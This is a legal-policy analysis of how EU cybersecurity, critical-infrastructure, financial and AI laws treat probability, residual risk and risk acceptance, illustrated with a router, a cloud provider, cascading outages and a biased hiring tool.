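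One argument against it is that Article 52(1) makes the appropriate assurance level depend on probability and impact. Attack potential is also arguably an indirect measure of likelihood. Far more people can run a downloaded program than can spend two months taking a chip apart, so demanding attacks should be rarer.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because difficulty limits how many people could carry out an attack, but how many will also depends on motive. An intelligence service may be almost certain to attack a particular ministry, however hard that is, and nobody may ever attack a garden sprinkler, even if doing so is easy. There is no agreed formula for converting 18 points into a yearly probability, and the scheme does not require one.

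The Cybersecurity Act uses a probabilistic test to choose the level and a test of attacker capability to decide whether a product passes. The study recorded only the first. The two tests fail in different ways. A company that underestimates the probability of an attack picks too low a level, while evaluators who underestimate what attackers can do may pass a product that is less secure than its level suggests, even if that level was well chosen. The AI Act also relies on capability, in its case that of the models, when it identifies the most powerful general-purpose models.

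### Supplier risk in the proposed revision

The European Commission's proposal of 20 January 2026 to replace the Cybersecurity Act would add "non-technical" risk, which laboratories cannot test. This risk concerns the supplier rather than the product, and above all the possibility that a foreign government could use a company for espionage or sabotage. The explanatory memorandum describes high-risk suppliers as those established in, or controlled from, a third country "posing cybersecurity concerns". A router with no flaws could therefore be excluded because of its supplier, even if a worse one from another supplier stayed on the market.

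This description depends on ownership and location and does not estimate how likely sabotage is. That is partly defensible, because governments have few past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a supplier that has behaved well for ten years could receive an order tomorrow. But a company can do little to disprove the suspicion. China told the World Trade Organization that non-technical risks are "highly unreasonable and arbitrary factors", according to the state-run Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). China has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the industry association DIGITALEUROPE raised a milder version of the complaint. Its *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) welcomed action on non-technical risks but asked for a clearer and more predictable procedure.

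The proposal still allows more conventional analysis. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment to identify a supply chain's key digital assets and the threats and vulnerabilities affecting them. The Commission would also have to study the economic effects before choosing any restrictions.

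Under Article 110 of the proposal, mobile operators would have up to 36 months from the publication of a list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from their key assets. The law would thus allow a risk that the EU had already judged too high to remain for up to three years. The likely reason is cost, since operators would have to buy, test and integrate new equipment while keeping their networks running.

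By the end of November 2026, the member states had reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, relays the report from Politico and adds that regulators would concentrate on individual companies, with the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Wider security assessments for each sector would cover risks from non-EU countries. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the decision problematic. If the change survives, authorities will have to justify excluding a particular supplier, and their reasons could include likelihood.

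Parliament has not yet voted. A provisional timetable from April 2026 schedules the industry committee's vote for January 2027 and the plenary vote for March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). The 2019 act, with its three assurance levels, stays in force until a new law replaces it.

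## The Cyber Resilience Act: how much product risk may remain

Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act are generally voluntary, so a manufacturer can usually sell a product without one. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets compulsory minimum security requirements for almost all hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It does not require products to be flawless, and it mostly leaves the manufacturer to decide when a product is secure enough to sell.

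### Ordinary and significant risk

Article 3(37) defines a cybersecurity risk as "the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident". Manufacturers must express it as a combination of the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood of the incident. As in the AI Act, the word "combination" allows them to use a risk matrix.

Under Article 3(38), a cybersecurity risk is "significant" if its technical characteristics justify assuming a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. Both the likelihood and the severity are required, so a flaw that could black out a region but that only a handful of people could exploit does not fit the literal definition. No one has to calculate a probability, because the technical characteristics can justify assuming that the likelihood is high. Article 54(2) requires market surveillance authorities, the national bodies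 that police products on sale, to consider non-technical factors as well, such as concerns about a supplier, which fits poorly with a definition based on technical characteristics.

The definition of significant cybersecurity risk matters because the authorities' strongest powers depend on it. If authorities suspect such a risk and find that the product breaks the act's rules, they can order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall it. Article 57 extends these powers to products that comply with the act but still present a significant cybersecurity risk and also endanger health or safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest. The legislature evidently expected that significant risk could remain in a product that met every requirement.

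### From risk assessment to sale

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to begin with a risk assessment that covers the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, the conditions of use and how long people are likely to keep it. The manufacturer must apply the results from planning through to maintenance, with the aim of "minimising cybersecurity risks".

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act sets out the essential requirements. Point 1 of Part I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Point 2 lists 13 more specific requirements, including secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and the ability to receive security updates. Another is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Part II covers how the manufacturer handles flaws, including those it discovers later.

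The 13 specific requirements apply only "where applicable", on the basis of the risk assessment. For each one, the manufacturer records whether it applies and, if so, how the product meets it. If a requirement does not apply, the technical documentation must contain a clear justification. For instance, a requirement to let users delete their data would not apply to a thermometer that stores none. Under Article 13(3), the manufacturer has no such choice for point 1 or Part II and must explain how it will apply those requirements.

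A manufacturer accepts risk at several of these steps, though it doesn't have to describe them that way. If it assumes that a machine will stay inside a locked factory, it accepts some of the risk of what could happen elsewhere. If it declares a requirement inapplicable because the danger seems slight, it accepts that danger. Because protection need only be "appropriate", the manufacturer can stop adding it before the risk reaches zero. Several of the specific requirements also allow some risk to remain, since the manufacturer must only "limit" the ways into a product or "reduce" the impact of an incident.

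For most products, the manufacturer can carry out the whole procedure itself. An authority can ask for the file later, and breaches of the essential requirements can lead to fines of up to EUR 15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Customers have no say in the decision, but Annex II in effect requires the manufacturer to disclose residual risk to them, though it does not use that term. The manufacturer must tell them about any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

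### A router with a small flaw

Suppose a manufacturer plans to launch a home router in the spring of 2028. During final testing, its engineers find that anyone on the home Wi-Fi can crash the router's settings page. The internet connection keeps working, no data leaks, and restarting the router restores the page. A fix would take six weeks. The engineers use a risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by magnitude, each graded from 1 to 4. They give the flaw a 2 for likelihood and a 1 for magnitude, so it scores 2 out of 16.

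If point 1 were the only requirement, the manufacturer could reasonably argue that the router's security was appropriate. But the Act also bans known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under Article 3(41), a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions", and a guest with the Wi-Fi password could do so. The definition concerns what an adversary is able to do and doesn't mention severity or frequency, so the low score does not help the manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act, like the Cybersecurity Act, therefore contains a capability test that its classification as probabilistic does not reflect.

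The manufacturer's best defence is the opening of point 2, which makes all 13 requirements depend on the risk assessment. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) emphasises this condition and treats the ban as a minimum standard, not a guarantee of security. The manufacturer could also argue that a documented finding of trivial risk makes the ban inapplicable. This argument seems weak, because "where applicable" more naturally means that a requirement suits the type of product, and routers can have exploitable flaws.

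Fixing the flaw first is safer. Article 6 may help with routers already in their boxes, because compliance under it assumes that the owner has installed any necessary security updates. A manufacturer could argue that the boxed routers comply if an update is ready on launch day, but not if the fix is still six weeks away.

Small changes in the facts lead to different results once the act applies in full:

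| Situation | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The flaw is in code that the router never runs and no attacker can reach | It is probably not exploitable, so the sale can go ahead |
| A guest can crash the settings page, and no fix exists | The ban probably prevents the sale |
| Engineers find the flaw in routers that customers already own | The manufacturer must fix it without delay, "in relation to the risks" |
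| An attacker has already used the flaw on a customer's router | The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours, however slight the harm |

Severity can therefore affect how urgently the manufacturer repairs a router already in use, but on a strict reading it does not matter for one still in the factory. This gives manufacturers some reason not to search too hard for flaws before launch, although Part II requires effective and regular security tests. Which flaws are "known" also changes quickly, particularly now that AI agents can find them cheaply.

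### Is residual risk really missing?

Ruohonen and colleagues write that residual and acceptable risks "remain unacknowledged" in the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The claim is correct as a statement about wording, since neither term appears in Annex I. Their evidence was the unmatched category in the earlier ATT&CK comparison.

The method made that result likely. Ruohonen and colleagues matched each countermeasure with the single requirement that represented it best. A category for cases where no countermeasure works well could hardly match a requirement to have a countermeasure. They also deliberately left risk analysis out of the comparison, though they noted that manufacturers should use it to prioritise the requirements. That was why they thought residual risk deserved particular attention.

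Most of the act's provisions on remaining risk are outside the essential requirements, in the justifications under Article 13, the warnings to users under Annex II and the powers over compliant products under Article 57. The five-act study counted implicit acknowledgement of remaining risk, so these provisions should have changed the act's entry in the table. The better criticism is that the act lacks a usable acceptance criterion, because the router's manufacturer cannot determine from the word "appropriate" whether a score of 2, 6 or 12 is too high.

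### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission has tried to clarify what "appropriate" means. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it published initial questions and answers in December 2025 and draft guidance on 3 March 2026. The final text of the guidance followed on 27 July. Orrick describes it as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act, reports that the Commission has approved it only as a draft and will formally adopt it once all the language versions are ready. The wording is unlikely to change before then.

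The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the act authoritatively. But Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the guidance is likely to be consulted by market surveillance authorities and by notified bodies, the independent organisations that examine certain products before sale.

*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by the security company SCHUTZWERK, explains that under the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), manufacturers must measure residual risk against the level of cybersecurity appropriate for the product. They have to consider the product's intended purpose, its foreseeable use, how long people will use it, and the users and assets that an incident would affect. Cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's own tolerance for risk are not enough on their own to show that the manufacturer has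 dealt with a risk adequately.

Under the NIST and Shirey definitions, an organisation can rely on its own appetite for risk or on cost, but a product's risk falls on customers. The company with the faulty router could not justify an early launch just because waiting would lose it six weeks of sales.

A manufacturer also cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem to the customer. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a note telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks does not replace a login on its controls. A protected environment can count in the product's favour only if it is real and the manufacturer has documented it.

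The guidance therefore supplies the concept of residual risk that the study could not find, and it rules out some bad reasons for accepting such risk. It is less helpful on how much risk may remain, because it treats residual risk as acceptable if the product's security is "appropriate", the word Annex I already uses.

### Acceptance criteria in the draft standards

The technical standards that the Commission has requested, known as harmonised standards, could be more precise. A working draft from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, includes sections on "Risk acceptance criteria" and "Residual risks", but in April 2026 both were still placeholders with instructions to the drafters. In the first section, the drafters were to "describe how to decide if residual risks are tolerable". In the second, they were to describe how to treat any such risks, for example by documenting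 them or informing the user.

Later versions may have filled these gaps. The April draft shows only that the standard-writers had recognised the question. The two sections are also in an annex marked "informative", which means that it offers explanation and advice. The draft's provisional wording gives legal effect to its "normative" clauses, which a company must follow to claim that it meets the standard. If this arrangement survives, a manufacturer could conform to the standard without using the annex's acceptance criteria.

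The draft also covers assumptions about attackers, such as that no state will attack the product or that nobody will use sophisticated or expensive techniques to spy on the hardware. These assumptions may be sensible for a home router, but they remove threats from the analysis before anyone estimates their likelihood. If an intelligence service does target a journalist's router, the journalist bears a residual risk that never appeared in the manufacturer's risk matrix. For the remaining threats, the draft requires an estimate of likelihood and magnitude but does not prescribe a method.

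### When a standard draws the line

Manufacturers have a strong reason to follow harmonised standards, because products that conform to them are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. An acceptance criterion in a standard's normative clauses could therefore determine, in practice, how much risk remains in products used in millions of homes.

For routers, the standard also affects who checks the product. Annex III lists routers as "important" products of class I. Products qualify for the list because of what they do for the security of other products or how much damage they could cause, and the criteria do not include the likelihood of an attack. A manufacturer may assess a class I product itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, or if it relies on equivalent Commission specifications or a suitable cybersecurity certificate. Otherwise, a notified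 body must examine the product. A lenient standard could therefore permit more risk and also let the manufacturer avoid an outside examiner who might have objected to that risk.

Standards still have advantages. Engineers can write one set of criteria for routers and another for door locks, and can revise them without new legislation. The Commission assesses each standard before publishing its reference, and it can issue its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver one. An authority that finds a dangerous product can trace the problem to a shortcoming in the standard. But this happens after people have bought the product, and the households that live with the risk are poorly placed to follow the technical drafting. The AI Act raises the same difficulty because it also relies on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems.

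Companies seem to need help with the general wording. Risto, Sethi and Katara (2025) surveyed 12 companies in the summer of 2024 for *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies*, and many found the requirement for an appropriate level of cybersecurity challenging. Risto and colleagues attribute this mainly to the work of setting up a secure development process, rather than to uncertainty about how much risk may remain. Some participants also struggled to tell which requirements of an existing industrial security standard applied to them, so a standard does not remove the need for judgement. The sample was small and mostly from Northern Europe, and all the manufacturers in it already had development processes based on that standard, so less experienced companies may find the act harder.

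### "Systemic risk" in the reporting rules

Article 16 introduces another kind of risk, systemic risk, without defining it. When a manufacturer reports an exploited flaw, the report normally goes to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA at the same time. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", such as when wider circulation would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit. If the agency concludes from this information that the EU's internal market faces a "systemic risk" to its security, it must recommend that the national team share the full report with ENISA and the other national teams.

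The term "systemic risk" appears to concern how far a problem could spread through the EU. The article does not specify how many countries or products must be affected, or how likely the spread must be. ENISA has to judge this without the full report, which is a reason to give it some latitude, and its judgement leads only to a recommendation. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" separately, in terms of the most capable AI models, so the phrase's meaning in one law cannot settle its meaning in the other.

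### Duties that apply now

In December 2026, only part of the act applies:

| Start date | Duties and rules |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on appointing and supervising notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Risk assessments, essential requirements and most other duties |

The reporting duty in Article 14 has no minimum level of risk. Ruohonen and colleagues found it odd that the article never mentions risk. This may be because exploitation is a matter of fact, so the manufacturer does not have to estimate its likelihood. The manufacturer must report a flaw once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency advises that a published method of attack does not trigger the duty if nobody has observed its use. After the first warning,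 the manufacturer must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, and a final report within 14 days of releasing a fix or workaround.

The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before it began, and it continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. The essential requirements will apply to those older products only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. If criminals exploit a flaw in a router bought in 2025, the manufacturer must report the flaw and inform the affected users, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the manufacturer to fix it.

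## NIS2, critical entities and finance: risk acceptance in the secondary rules

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds companies that make connected products, while NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive bind organisations that keep services running, such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers. Neither directive has a rule for accepting leftover risk, but secondary rules provide one for some of these organisations. The most important of those secondary rules had been in force for nine months when Ruohonen and colleagues released their study.

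### One definition of risk, two kinds of incident

NIS2 (available on EUR-Lex) and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, European Parliament and Council, 2022) both define risk as the Cyber Resilience Act does, by combining the likelihood of an incident with the size of the loss or disruption. But they define "incident" differently. In NIS2, it is an event that compromises data or the services of a computer system. In the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, it is an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. For example, the theft of a water company's customer records without any interruption to the water supply is an incident only under NIS2, while a landslide that breaks the company's main pipe is one only under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

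The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) leaves out matters that NIS2 covers, so a water company that its government has identified as critical assesses its cyber risks under NIS2 and its other risks under CER.

### The duties in Article 21

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to an organisation's systems and to limit the effect of incidents on its customers and on other services. To judge what is proportionate, the organisation considers its size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact". It may also take cost into account. The measures must cover at least ten topics:

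- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- business continuity, including backups and crisis management
- supply chain security
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
- cryptography
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

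None of the ten measures concerns how much risk may remain, though the directive assumes that some will. It defines security as the ability of systems to resist harmful events "at a given level of confidence", which is less than certainty. Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve the measures, and its members can be liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. By approving the measures, the board in effect also approves the risk they leave, but neither article requires anyone to tell the board what that risk is. The directive therefore acknowledges residual risk at least implicitly, so the study's empty cell for NIS2 is doubtful.

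NIS2 also defines a "significant" cyber threat without reference to likelihood, as one whose technical characteristics suggest that it could have a severe impact. Where applicable, organisations must tell customers who might be affected by such a threat how they can protect themselves.

### Does NIS2 cover floods?

Recital 72 of NIS2 is about crisis management by the EU. It lists the European Commission's existing responsibilities, which include early warning systems for natural disasters, and does not exempt data centres from preparing for floods. It therefore does not support Ruohonen and colleagues, who relied on it to classify NIS2 as covering only man-made risks.

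Recital 79 concerns the measures that organisations must take. It gives fire and flood as examples of hazards and calls for protection from "system failures, human error, malicious acts or natural phenomena". Recitals do not create duties on their own, but Article 21 requires an all-hazards approach that protects both computer systems and their physical environment.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive supports the reading that NIS2 covers more than man-made risks. It exempts digital infrastructure, such as data centres, from its main duties because the all-hazards duties in NIS2 are at least equivalent. If NIS2 covered only man-made risks, neither directive would require a data centre to prepare for a flood.

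In the study's defence, NIS2 covers natural hazards only when they threaten computer systems. The study also discusses the all-hazards approach, which it takes to mean multiple risks that may trigger one another. But the study's own definition places a natural disaster that affects important assets in the category of other risks, and a flooded server room fits that description. The corrected count would be three acts that cover only man-made risks and two that also cover other risks. This doesn't affect the finding on residual risk. However, the study suggests that non-probabilistic methods might be especially useful for natural hazards, and those hazards concern many more organisations than its table indicates.

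### Residual risk in the rules for digital companies

NIS2 required the Commission to adopt detailed rules for certain digital businesses. The result was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which is binding and entered into force in November 2024. It covers:

- providers of domain name services and registries of top-level domains such as .eu
- cloud providers, data centres and content delivery networks, which store copies of web content close to users
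- companies that manage other organisations' IT or its security
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures, for example

The regulation's annex contains risk tolerance and risk appetite, the two notions in the study's empty row. A company must "establish the risk tolerance level in accordance with the risk appetite". It must also set risk criteria, analyse the likelihood and impact of each risk, and compare the results with the criteria. Residual risks "shall be accepted by management bodies" or by accountable people with the authority to manage risks, as long as the management body receives adequate reports. The company must document its reasons for accepting them and review the whole assessment at least once a year. If an independent review finds a problem, the company must correct it or accept the residual risk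 under its "risk acceptance criteria".

Suppose a cloud provider accepts any single risk with an expected loss of up to EUR 50,000 a year. After installing backup generators, it still estimates a 1% yearly chance of a two-day outage, which would cost it EUR 3 million. The residual risk is EUR 30,000 a year, so management accepts it. But the hospitals and shops that use the service would lose another EUR 40 million. With their losses included, the expected loss is EUR 430,000 a year (0.01 × EUR 43 million), more than eight times the limit.

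The provider may not ignore those losses, because Article 2 of the regulation requires it to consider the societal and economic impact of incidents. But it sets its tolerance level according to its own appetite for risk, and the annex does not specify how much weight to give a hospital's losses. The provider's management must state a limit and take responsibility for it, although customers would bear most of the harm from a bad decision.

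Recital 11 seems to conflict with the annex because it lists accepting a risk as an option only "in exceptional cases". The most likely explanation is that the recital concerns risks a company leaves untreated, while the annex concerns the risk that remains after treatment. The regulation does not state this distinction, so a company that accepts many untreated risks is likely to face questions from its supervisor.

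Likelihood is also missing from the test for which incidents companies must report. The regulation mostly uses thresholds of severity:

| Type of company | An incident is significant if, for example, |
|---|---|
| Any covered company | it could cause a death, or a direct loss above EUR 500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| Cloud provider | the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes |
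| Data centre | the service is completely unavailable for any length of time |
| Trust service provider | the service is completely unavailable for more than 20 minutes |

A company must also report attackers who have broken into its network and are waiting to disrupt it later, because of what their access would allow them to do. These reporting rules don't determine what a company may tolerate. But Recital 13 encourages companies to set a "maximum tolerable downtime", an acceptance criterion measured in hours that they can apply without knowing how often outages occur.

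ENISA published its *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) to help companies apply the regulation. The guidance is not binding, and under Recital 7 it does not relieve companies of the duty to identify and document their own risks. It is aimed only at the companies the regulation covers. NIS2 covers 18 sectors, as ENISA noted when it announced the guidance, and most of them have no such detailed requirements at EU level.

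The study's entry for NIS2 describes the directive alone, so a cloud provider that relied on it would miss a binding duty.

### Finance names the risk that remains

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It replaces the corresponding duties in NIS2, which gives way to sector-specific laws that are at least as demanding. Article 6 of the act itself requires a financial company to set a tolerance level for information and communication technology (ICT) risk, in line with its risk appetite. The company must also analyse its "impact tolerance" for disruptions, meaning how much disruption it could bear, not how often disruption occurs.

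The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets technical standards under DORA, requires a financial company to choose measures that bring its ICT risks within its tolerance level and then identify the risks that remain. The company must decide who is responsible for accepting residual risks that "exceed the financial entity's risk tolerance level". It must also keep an inventory of the residual risks it has accepted, with a justification, and review those risks at least once a year.

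A bank may therefore accept a risk above its own tolerance level. If replacing an old payment system would take two years, the bank can keep using it in the meantime, provided that the responsible person accepts the excess risk and the bank records why. Exceeding the tolerance level triggers a formal decision, much as a high residual risk triggers consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR. The bank can make that decision internally, whereas a hospital with a high residual risk to patients' data must consult an outside authority.

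Certain smaller financial companies follow a simplified version of the rules. Article 31, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, also requires them to set risk tolerance levels and to have mitigation strategies "at least" for risks outside those levels. The levels have a direct legal effect as acceptance criteria, because the article does not require a strategy for risks within them.

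Because finance has a long tradition of measuring risk, a hospital or a postal service arguably needs looser rules. That is a good reason not to impose a common risk tolerance figure, but a weaker one for omitting the duty to choose a figure, since neither DORA nor its standards set a bank's tolerance level. A hospital board could also decide how many hours the hospital can manage without electronic patient records.

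### When one failure causes another

A tolerance level that each company sets for itself is also limited because it depends on the company's own estimate of its risks, and companies that provide essential services rely on one another.

Suppose a power company, a mobile network and a water company each estimate a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure from causes within their own operations. If the failures were independent, the chance that all three would fail in the same year would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the water pumps need electricity, and the batteries in the phone masts last only a few hours, so a serious power failure would stop all three services. The chance of a triple failure is therefore about 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than if the failures were independent.

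This is a cascading failure, in which the breakdown of one service brings down others. Even if each company's 1% were a good estimate of its internal risk, adding the estimates together would not reveal the danger. The companies would also underestimate the damage. Repair crews need phones, so the power cut would last longer than the power company expects. A family without electricity, water or a working phone may be unable to call an ambulance, and none of the companies would find that harm by looking only at its own service.

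Probability theory can handle this kind of dependence. An analyst with a complete map of the connections could calculate the chance of a triple failure, but a single company rarely has such a map because it may not know who supplies its suppliers. Large cascades are also rare, so there are few past cases from which to estimate their frequency.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive addresses part of the problem. Under Article 12, a critical entity must consider which sectors depend on it and which it depends on, including in neighbouring countries. Governments must assess how a disruption in one sector could affect others, and they share the relevant findings with the critical entities. When they decide which organisations are critical, they also consider dependence between sectors, whether customers have an alternative and whether the area is isolated. A small water company on an island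 could therefore qualify even though few people use it.

Ruohonen and colleagues doubt that existing risk analysis frameworks can handle cascading effects. The division between NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds to the difficulty, because a cyberattack on a control system may end up emptying a reservoir. The directives require authorities to coordinate, but someone still has to connect the risk assessments made under each.

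Practical experience is limited so far. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities and another month to notify them. The entities then have nine months to assess their risks, so even in countries that met the deadlines, some first assessments are not due until May 2027.

### Advice for critical entities

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (July 2026) advise critical entities on the measures they should take. The guidelines recommend that operators look beyond their direct dependencies. They interpret "appropriate" measures as "risk-based or impact-based", so an operator may justify a measure by the severity of a failure alone.

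The advice includes keeping enough fuel to run backup power for at least 72 hours and designing infrastructure to fail safely. In the earlier example, 72 hours of fuel would keep the water pumps running through a two-day power cut, whether such cuts happen every year or once a century, so the water company would not need to estimate the power company's reliability. The residual risk would be a power cut of more than three days, or generators that fail to start.

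The advice on prevention, protection, response and recovery does not include a step in which management accepts such a risk. According to the guidelines, appropriate measures can even make an operator "fully resilient", which would leave no risk to accept. That is unrealistic, and the guidelines also describe proportionate measures as "not excessive", which implies that an operator may stop adding measures at some point. The guidelines list the regulation for digital companies and ENISA's guidance as further references, so a water company could voluntarily use the acceptance procedure. The directive also requires the Commission to adopt binding technical specifications, which could make such a procedure compulsory.

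### How much of the gap is left

Whether EU law requires an organisation to make an explicit decision about remaining risk depends on its business:

| Organisation and risk | Must it set a tolerance level? | Must it record why it accepted a residual risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, cyber risk | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, ICT risk | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital, cyber risk under NIS2 | No EU-wide rule | No EU-wide rule |
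| Water company, flood risk to its pipes | No EU-wide rule | No EU-wide rule |

Some electricity companies also have to set risk acceptance criteria and decide whether to accept residual risk under a separate EU code on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366.

An online marketplace must have its managers accept residual risk, while a hospital has no equivalent duty under NIS2, so the duty does not depend on how much harm a failure could cause. According to NIS2, the digital businesses needed common rules because they operate across borders. That is a sensible reason to treat those businesses alike, but it doesn't show that hospitals need less discipline in deciding which risks to tolerate.

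In practice the difference may be smaller, because member states can set stricter rules and the Commission can extend detailed requirements to other sectors. The regulation's annex also draws on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security that requires risk acceptance criteria. A hospital that follows the standard will have made much the same decisions as a cloud provider, though NIS2 does not require it to do so.

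The study's finding therefore holds for the wording of the two directives, but not for digital companies under the implementing regulation, electricity companies under their own code, or finance, which the study excluded. Even for digital and financial companies, the rules require an acceptance criterion but do not limit how much risk it can allow. A cloud provider with a large appetite for risk can set a high tolerance level, document its reasons and comply with the annex's procedure. Its supervisor could still object that the resulting security was not "appropriate to the risks posed", but would then have to decide how much risk was too much, because the law gives no figure.

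## The AI Act's tiers: prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk systems

A cloud provider's management must formally accept residual risk under an implementing regulation, not under NIS2 itself. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has a similar duty in its main text. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as the cyber acts do. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". None of the five cyber acts contains an equivalent sentence. Under the 2025 study's coding rule, the AI Act would count as probabilistic and would also belong in the study's empty row for acceptable or residual risk.

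How much the Act demands depends on the system's tier:

| Tier | Example | Main consequence | Who accepts the remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Real-time face recognition by police in public places | A ban with narrow exceptions | Nobody, outside the exceptions |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management and other mandatory requirements | The provider, at least at first |
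| Minimal-risk | Spam filter | No mandatory requirements | The legislature, in advance |

Many descriptions of the Act add a "limited-risk" tier for systems such as chatbots, which must meet transparency duties. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves this tier out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level of risk. General-purpose AI models have separate rules in Articles 51 to 55.

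### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is by being a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or helping judges interpret the law.

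According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), only systems that present significant risks are high-risk. For products, the Act infers that risk from the AI's role in safety and the need for a third-party assessment, rather than having it estimated for each system.

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document it and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation, as the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

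The AI Act does not define "significant" risk. Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whom it could affect. The final list of definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, omits that definition and does not define residual or acceptable risk either.

### Article 9, applied to a hiring tool

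Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and draws up shortlists. The first version shortlists 40% of qualified applicants from the ethnic majority but only 28% of equally qualified applicants from a minority. The gap keeps 120 of every 1,000 qualified minority applicants off the shortlist. The tool profiles people, so it is high-risk regardless of how dangerous the provider thinks it is.

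Article 9, in the consolidated text given by the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a process that runs for the tool's whole life:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. Discrimination is the obvious one here.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below the cut-off without opening a single CV.
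3. It evaluates other risks that show up in data from monitoring after the sale, such as a bias against older applicants that appears only in one country.
4. It adopts measures against the risks.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". Because postcodes can reveal ethnicity, it might remove them from the data and retrain the model. To check the result, it needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which is sensitive data. Article 4a, added by the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), allows this use under strict safeguards if other data would not be good enough. For risks that it cannot eliminate, the provider must add controls where appropriate, such as a human review of applicants just below the cut-off. It must also give employers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

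Before selling the tool, the provider tests it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Suppose the provider allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the groups' shortlisting rates, and the corrected tool shortlists 37% of the minority group and 40% of the other. The measured gap of 3 points is within the threshold, but if the provider tested only 400 applicants from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 4 points in the minority's favour to about 10 points against it. Article 9 does not specify how certain the provider must be, so a provider could pass or fail the same tool by choosing a different confidence level.

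If the 3-point gap is real, 30 out of every 1,000 qualified minority applicants still miss out. Article 9(5) requires that this residual risk be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgement matters because small biases can add up. The tool might slightly disadvantage minority applicants, older applicants and people with career breaks. Each bias might be tolerable by itself, but a 55-year-old minority applicant returning from parental leave would face all three.

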